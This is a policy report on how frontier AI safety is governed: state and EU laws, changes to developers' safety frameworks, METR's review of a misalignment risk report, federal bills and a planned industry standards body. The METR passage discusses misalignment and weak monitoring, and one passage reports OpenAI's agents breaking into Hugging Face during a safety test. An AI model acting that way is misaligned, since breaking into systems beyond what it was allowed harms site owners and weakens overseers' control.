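| Computing power used in training | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
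| Annual revenue at which the full duties apply | No minimum | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The New York penalty comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In December, Hochul had announced penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

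### Testing before release, in five texts

The table follows one promise, to test for catastrophic capabilities before release, from the companies' own texts into the three laws.

| Text | Duty to test | Who decides what is too dangerous | If a model is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | At set intervals during development | Anthropic | Pause until safeguards are ready |
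| Seoul commitments | Before deployment | Each company | Do not develop or deploy |
| EU code | Before release, with a report to the Commission | Each company, for four kinds of risk the code names | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| SB 53 | As the company's framework describes, with a published summary at release | Each company | Whatever the framework provides |
| RAISE Act | Much as in California | Each company | Whatever the framework provides |

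The EU code retains the promise to hold back a dangerous model, but the two American state laws do not. *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework and to comply with it. A promise to pause is enforceable if the framework contains one, but the law does not require the developer to make one.

California's legislature wrote some rules itself, and these are the same for every large developer, whatever its framework contains. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they may not punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger.

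Each company chooses its own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. A developer could set a very high threshold, test for it with a few questions and probably still satisfy California's law, provided it described its approach honestly. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), it must also explain how it takes account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". That phrase could give some legal weight to the Frontier Model Forum's reports and to any rules from the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan. But a developer only has to describe how it uses such practices, not follow them.

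A duty to follow one's own framework also gives a company a reason to write it vaguely, because precise promises are easier to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work by itself for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous, according to *Fortune*.

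New York may eventually do more than California. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the amended act gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department could use those powers to require more detail in frameworks, but would have to stay within a statute that no longer prohibits any model release.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

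Developers were revising their frameworks well before these laws took effect. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The next month Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that level. Other revisions added protections. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for.

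The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. Firstpost reported that the company would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" and that it blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay a model if its leaders believed both that the company led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

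Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This serious argument resembles the chemical industry's problem with free riders. It supports a law that makes every developer meet the same standard before release, but gives little support to laws under which each developer writes its own standard.

Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had presented the earlier promise as firm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, but never of keeping it only if competitors adopted something similar. The 2023 text allowed for revision, so Anthropic did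 not break its own procedure, but a promise to pause has little value if the company can withdraw it when a pause becomes expensive.

None of the three laws would have prevented the change. SB 53 was already in force, but it lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic had also published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company can therefore leave its most demanding promises out of the document the law makes enforceable.

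The RAISE Act, which follows California's approach, had not yet taken effect. Anthropic has signed the EU code, so it must still withhold a model in Europe if it finds the risk unacceptable, but Anthropic sets the criteria for that decision. The European Commission can now challenge a developer's assessment and restrict a model or order its withdrawal, none of which it could do in February.

### METR's review of a self-assessment

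Anthropic's new policy relies heavily on risk reports instead of the fixed pause. In these reports, the company assesses the danger from its models, and the policy provides for outside review of some of them. METR tested this approach in a review published in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July.

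METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

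This is useful evidence about self-assessment, though it concerns only one company that was willing to let outsiders look. The report's conclusion held up, but much of its reasoning did not, and the remaining reasoning will become weaker as models improve. A reader of the public version could not have discovered the problem with monitoring. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments but lets them redact trade secrets and security details, so the public will often be unable to find similar problems.

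In November METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much the company's AI research had accelerated. German banks also erred in their own favour when they rated their borrowers, but researchers could compare those ratings with thousands of actual defaults. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes against which to check developers' estimates. Outside reviewers therefore have to examine the methods and evidence behind those estimates, but SB 53 does not guarantee them the access they need.

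### Who published only because of a law

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI had all published frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The law therefore did little to increase the number of large American developers with one.

xAI is the most likely example of a company that acted under legal pressure. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, published only a draft in February 2025 and missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version. It finished the document in August, about three weeks after the European duties began. The timing fits a response to the law, but xAI had already been working on the text and may just have been late. The French developer Mistral may be another example. It was not on METR's list, but it signed the European code and so accepted a duty to write a framework and give it to the Commission.

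The laws have probably done more to stop companies from abandoning their safety frameworks than to stop them from weakening individual commitments. Anthropic could drop a promise in 2026, but no large developer can now lawfully operate in California without a published framework, or knowingly publish a false account of how well it follows one. The laws have raised the minimum standard for disclosure. There is not yet any evidence that they have raised it for safeguards, and no study appears to have compared developers' testing before and after SB 53.

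### Bills that would set the content

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, and lists laws in California and New York and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. States can spread a weak legislative model by copying one another, and New York gave up a stronger rule to match California's. Members of Congress then proposed barring states from going further.

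In July 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers would still write their own frameworks, but a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for them. Each framework would need an annual independent audit. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

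The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the true chance is 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model should fail. The result depends on estimates that nobody can check against past catastrophes, and the developer has an incentive to overstate the benefits and understate the risk.

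The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, and it named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this ban and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. If the bill had passed in that form and the federal requirements had proved weak, states could not have corrected them.

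Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Anthropic had blamed weak regulation when it dropped its promise to pause, and its support for a draft that gave the government limited power to block models made that explanation less convincing.

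Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised act would set minimum federal standards and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. Two stronger proposals followed. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three and found that none would override stricter state laws.

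| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Federal licensing regime | Independent verifiers | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release |
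| California's recommendations | State | Independent testers | State can order an emergency shutdown |

The SAFE AI Act would replace the industry's norms most completely. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in less than five months in 2026, from 3.0 in February to 3.4 in July, so the frameworks could look very different by then.

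Governor Newsom commissioned the report behind California's proposals in September, when he also ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and have the power to cap recursive self-improvement. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor accused the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. SB 53, which he signed, also lets companies choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards.

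So far this looks less like lock-in than LIBOR or the output floor did. California began to reconsider its approach within a year of passing SB 53, and a developer can change its framework without rewriting millions of contracts. But the November report contains only recommendations. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry them out.

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may still move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The White House is already acting without a statute. According to Hashim and colleagues, its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. New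 York's law, which takes effect the next day, does not require developers to hire them.

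## The AI labs' plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA

The White House's December deadline for hiring safety auditors does not settle who is competent to audit a frontier developer or what the auditor should check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a private body to help answer both questions, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) for American brokers. But FINRA's power comes from an act of Congress and a supervising agency, and the planned authority has neither.

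### From a law student's article to the White House

The idea reached Washington quickly. In April 2026, Thomas, then a Harvard law student, argued in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition was making AI companies cut back on safety, because a company that tests for longer releases its models later and loses customers. Thomas wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and make every frontier developer join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The Frontier Model Forum could become that SRO, since every major American lab except xAI already belonged to it.

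In his example, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, and its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it without doing so, the forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the forum did nothing, the agency could sue.

A predictable regulator became more attractive to the labs after June, when they saw what they might face without one. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to one of its models at the government's request. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal.

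Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published on 25 June 2026, links to Thomas's article and proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, under a federal agency. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework, but not whether the framework was strict enough. A developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO. Audits against common standards would come later.

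Google's list of precedents includes some real SROs, such as FINRA, but also the American Medical Association, which doctors need not join to practise. Walker (2026) describes the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, a summary of the paper.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, followed on 14 July with a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a body that would test the most capable models under federal oversight. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the idea. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year. Two days later, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic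 agreed in outline that outsiders should test frontier models before public release and that some body should be able to limit access to dangerous ones.

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Banks worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks would set safety standards jointly with the AI industry. The report left unclear what tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. Thomas thought the SEC was a poor choice on technical grounds. It has more experience supervising SROs than any other agency, but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

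### How the plan lost its supervisor

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to the White House plan in a phone call with President Trump in the week of 17 August. Accounts of the call differ. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026, citing Business Insider) reports that he did not ask Trump to scrap the plan but wanted the body's appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that he advised against the idea.

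The plan was still under consideration on 4 September, when the White House was weighing two industry-run models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. It then stalled. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, this was because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account, 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, stresses opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The two explanations may both be right, since officials could have withheld their support because of these objections. But both rest on anonymous sources, so the two executives' influence is best treated as likely rather than proven.

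The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. They were already in talks, which had begun before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a body "without government oversight" that the companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

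Zuckerberg, meanwhile, drafted the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and a group of chief executives agreed to on 29 September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. The accord lists safety controls in four layers but sets no deadline or penalty for labs that ignore them, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

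A mild promise that most of an industry has joined can forestall stricter rules. This one didn't stop the White House from setting its deadline for auditors, or members of Congress from proposing tougher bills. The three labs do not appear to have announced the launch of their authority by early December, so Hassabis's target of a working body by the end of the year looks hard to meet.

### Four planned functions

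The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing promises, and qualify auditors.

Common rules on reporting incidents may be the easiest of these to agree on. During a safety test this year, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Other labs could learn from such an event, but only if the lab involved describes it promptly and in enough detail. California already requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. A private body could also collect reports of near misses and circulate them among its members, although members might hesitate to give competitors embarrassing or commercially useful details.

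Turning past promises into standards will be harder because the promises have changed. Under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own limit on risk, whereas a common standard could set one limit for all of them. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause, and OpenAI lets itself relax some safeguards if a competitor does. The authority could therefore standardise either the early promises or the weaker current ones, and its founders have an interest in which it chooses.

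If the authority qualifies auditors, it could stop developers from hiring friendly firms with no relevant skills, but auditors would still want to be hired again. The card networks' council also approves its scanning companies, yet all six that researchers tested certified a flawed shop. The authority would need to test its auditors, for example by checking whether they find a known dangerous ability in a model. It also may not exist by 31 December, the deadline for developers to hire auditors.

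### Membership, testing and CAISI

The founders have not settled who can or must join. The working group expects that the authority will write the benchmarks that decide which models need an assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round but could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough.

Who would do the testing is also undecided. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models. Some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources for all the tests now needed, and some want the proposed authority to add to CAISI's work. The members have not agreed how to divide the work between the two bodies or avoid duplicating it.

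One sensible way to divide the testing would be by whether it requires classified information. Testing whether a model could help to design a nuclear weapon may require such information, which a private body can obtain only with the government's help. Tests for deception or ordinary software flaws do not require it and could move to the labs' standards body. The government would still depend on that body for much of what it knew about the models.

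The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, some of whom nobody had yet approached. They include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Two possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but METR might seek the authority's approval as an auditor. Christiano's board seat could also disqualify him as an independent governor if the authority copied FINRA's rule against material ties to members.

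### The designs compared

In April, Thomas's proposal gave each member company a seat on the board. By July he preferred elected industry seats, because a board with a seat for every company would become too large once it had enough independent members to form a majority, and because a company that needs its rivals' votes is less able to push rules that favour only itself.

| | Hassabis | Thomas, July version | Standards Authority, as reported |
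|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Labs whose models pass capability benchmarks, voluntary at first | Compulsory for domestic developers above 10²⁶ training operations | Undecided |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | A charge on companies that supply computing power | Unclear |
| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Independent majority, with elected industry seats | Unclear, with leaders under discussion |
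| Approval of rules | Not specified | Supervisor approves every rule and can write its own | No government approval |
| Sanctions | None at first, later no US release for models that fail | Extra tests or monitoring, with suspension and large fines left to the supervisor | Not set out |
| Supervision | Federal government | New agency built from part of CAISI | None |

The charge on computing power is meant to keep the SRO from depending on any one developer. A body financed by three labs could lose about a third of its income if one left. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million a year. If American customers spent $200 billion a year on computing for AI, a charge of 0.1% would raise $200 million, which would pay 200 such engineers and leave nothing for other expenses.

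Under Thomas's proposal, a candidate for independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones. On a board with five industry governors and eight independents, three people from the industry could therefore block anyone they thought too strict. Thomas reasonably wants governors whom the industry respects, but those three could use the same rule to keep out the industry's best critics.

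As reported, the labs' plan lacks the features that make FINRA hard to ignore. Developers would not have to join, and they could leave if they disliked a ruling. No agency would approve the rules or hear appeals. FINRA can expel a broker from the business, but an expelled AI developer could keep selling its models. The closest precedent is the voluntary conference that investment bankers formed in 1936, before Congress gave dealers' associations legal powers.

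The authority could still gain some power indirectly. Large customers might buy only from members, and California already asks developers to explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices". Thomas suggests that the government could buy only from companies that comply with approved standards.

### Voluntary first, compulsory later

Hassabis wants labs to begin by sharing models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them to be deployed in the United States. A trial period makes sense because testers find a test's flaws by using it, and a flawed test that became compulsory at once could hold back a safe model and let a dangerous one through.

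But he does not say who would decide that the trial had succeeded, or by when. A lab that preferred the voluntary system could keep finding faults in the tests. Constantin observes that every binding review Washington had proposed up to early September was later made voluntary. Membership of FINRA's predecessor stayed voluntary for 44 years. A statute could prevent a similar wait by setting a date on which the tests become binding unless the supervisor finds that they don't work.

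Others would skip the voluntary stage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported the 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers, but the governor vetoed it. Thomas also wants compulsory membership, because a careful lab that follows a voluntary rule loses customers, while a careless lab can ignore the rule. The planned authority would have this problem if its members accepted a 30-day review and Meta did not, since Meta would gain a month on each release.

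### The labs as their own judges

Critics of the plan say its founders have a conflict of interest. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, as Stan reports. Thomas replies that companies influence every kind of regulator, and a self-regulatory organization would at least replace private lobbying with a formal process in which outsiders could comment. He also thinks members would want strict enforcement against their rivals, because each rule costs some companies more than others.

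The first reply works for the SRO that Thomas designed, with a supervisor and published proposals, but does little for a body that has neither. The second reply depends on the members having different interests. Nasdaq's dealers were rivals too, but they all profited from wide spreads and punished those who broke the convention. Three labs could likewise agree to treat one another leniently if each expected to need leniency later. Thomas sees an advantage in small numbers, since the public and the supervisor can watch a dozen labs more closely than FINRA's more than 3,000 firms, but this also requires a supervisor.

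Outsiders also need information. Two professors exposed the dealers' convention using price data that anyone could obtain, but Google's plan would keep final audit reports confidential. Some secrecy is necessary because a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. The authority could still publish the auditor's conclusion, the tests used and the number of unresolved faults without revealing the method of attack.

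There is also a dispute about what such a body would leave out. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Under Google's plan, the special regulator would handle threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while harms from everyday chatbots would be left mostly to existing law, with some additions. The division is defensible because the two kinds of harm call for different expertise, but a company that sells chatbots to hundreds of millions of people gains if lawmakers focus mostly on rarer dangers.

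### Open models and newcomers

Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the model after release. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, but the authority may exclude open models at first.

Some people in the industry have the opposite worry, that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will have no say in its standards. Suppose the authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a model within a day of discovering a dangerous flaw. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could meet this reasonable-sounding rule for the models they run on their own servers, but no open-weight developer could, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

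Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board and apply the same tests to open and closed models. Thomas would keep companies that deploy open-weight models out of the SRO and have the supervisor write their rules. This would protect those companies from their competitors, but only because a public agency would make the decisions. If the labs' authority excludes open developers and no public agency sets their rules, they will have no vote and no protection from their competitors.

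On newcomers, Thomas argues that compliance costs would hardly matter to a company that already spends billions of dollars on computing. That was fair for most American frontier labs in April. The argument is weaker if cheaper models can reach the frontier, and in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems. A threshold based on computing power could miss a cheap but dangerous model. Hassabis's benchmarks would catch it, but they would also subject a small company to the same tests as Google.

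Foreign developers pose another difficulty. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering foreign models that don't meet the SRO's rules. The ban would cover most business use, although a determined individual could still download an open model. A private authority can't impose such a ban, so its standards would apply to Moonshot only if Moonshot or its customers chose to follow them.

### The constitution and the value of an early start

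If Congress gave an AI SRO binding powers, the SRO would face the objections FINRA now faces in court. Thomas would give the SRO's supervisor the final say and let it edit rules, to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine. He would also limit those edits to keep a politically motivated supervisor from taking over the drafting. Those limits would have to be loose, because a federal appeals court rejected the horse-racing authority's powers when the supervisor could not change the authority's rules.

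Fines could cause more trouble. FINRA defends itself against claims to a jury trial partly by citing the long history of voluntary membership in brokers' associations. An AI body with compulsory membership from the start could not use that defence. Thomas's proposal to leave substantial fines to the supervisor might not solve the problem, since the Supreme Court has required juries in some cases brought by a government agency.

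The labs' planned authority avoids most of these objections because it would have no government power to misuse. Its supporters can add that it could start sooner because it needs no statute. Even Thomas accepts that a new independent agency could take years to set up. The Cato Institute's complaint that federal control has slowed FINRA down also supports the case for the labs' plan.

A drawback of starting early is that the first norms may last. Thomas says one reason for developers to take part in a provisional body is that they would be setting "norms likely to persist through formal recognition". That would certainly appeal to developers, but anyone who thinks the first norms will be too weak has reason to want public approval before those norms take hold.

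### Why antitrust law matters

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Three labs could probably agree lawfully to run the same test for biological risk and publish the results, because customers could compare the models and each lab would still decide when to release its own. If the labs instead agreed not to release a more capable model before March, a court could see this as a limit on output, because customers who would have bought one in January could not, and no lab could win them by releasing sooner. A rule that no member may release a model until it passes a common test carries a legal risk between these two, and the risk grows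 the longer the test takes. The riskiest part of Hassabis's design is the power to tighten the system by "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the safety argument could not justify the ban. An AI lab would be making a similar argument if it defended an agreement with rivals to slow development by saying that competition makes AI dangerous, although the possible harm is far greater.

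Standards bodies can also break the law by shutting out a rival. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with about 230 new members and narrowly defeated a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that one of the steel companies was not immune from an antitrust claim. An open-weight developer could bring a similar claim if the labs' authority wrote a rule that only closed models could meet.

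Congress gave standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits in 2004. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work, and a body that notifies the government in advance risks paying only actual damages instead of triple. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part, and the body must have open procedures, balanced interests and a right of appeal, so three competing labs working in private might not qualify.

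On 18 September, three days after OpenAI confirmed the talks, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, because executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. A founding charter for the authority would be an agreement, so the dispute would then be about whether its rules restrained competition unreasonably. This makes the authority's exact powers over release very important.

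Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of work. Labs can probably share test methods and incident reports without a waiver if they keep prices and release plans out of the discussion. A joint decision to slow down is much harder to defend without legal protection.

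In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts answered a question about this. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since an exemption meant for safety could also protect an agreement to keep out competitors. But guidance covers only what the government plans to prosecute, and neither guidance nor an informal waiver would stop subscribers from suing.

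Thomas would close the gap with a statute that exempts safety coordination from antitrust law when an agency supervises it. He suggests that, until Congress passes one, the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can shield voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust claims. The government must sponsor and monitor these agreements, so the labs would have to accept some of the public oversight that their current plan lacks.
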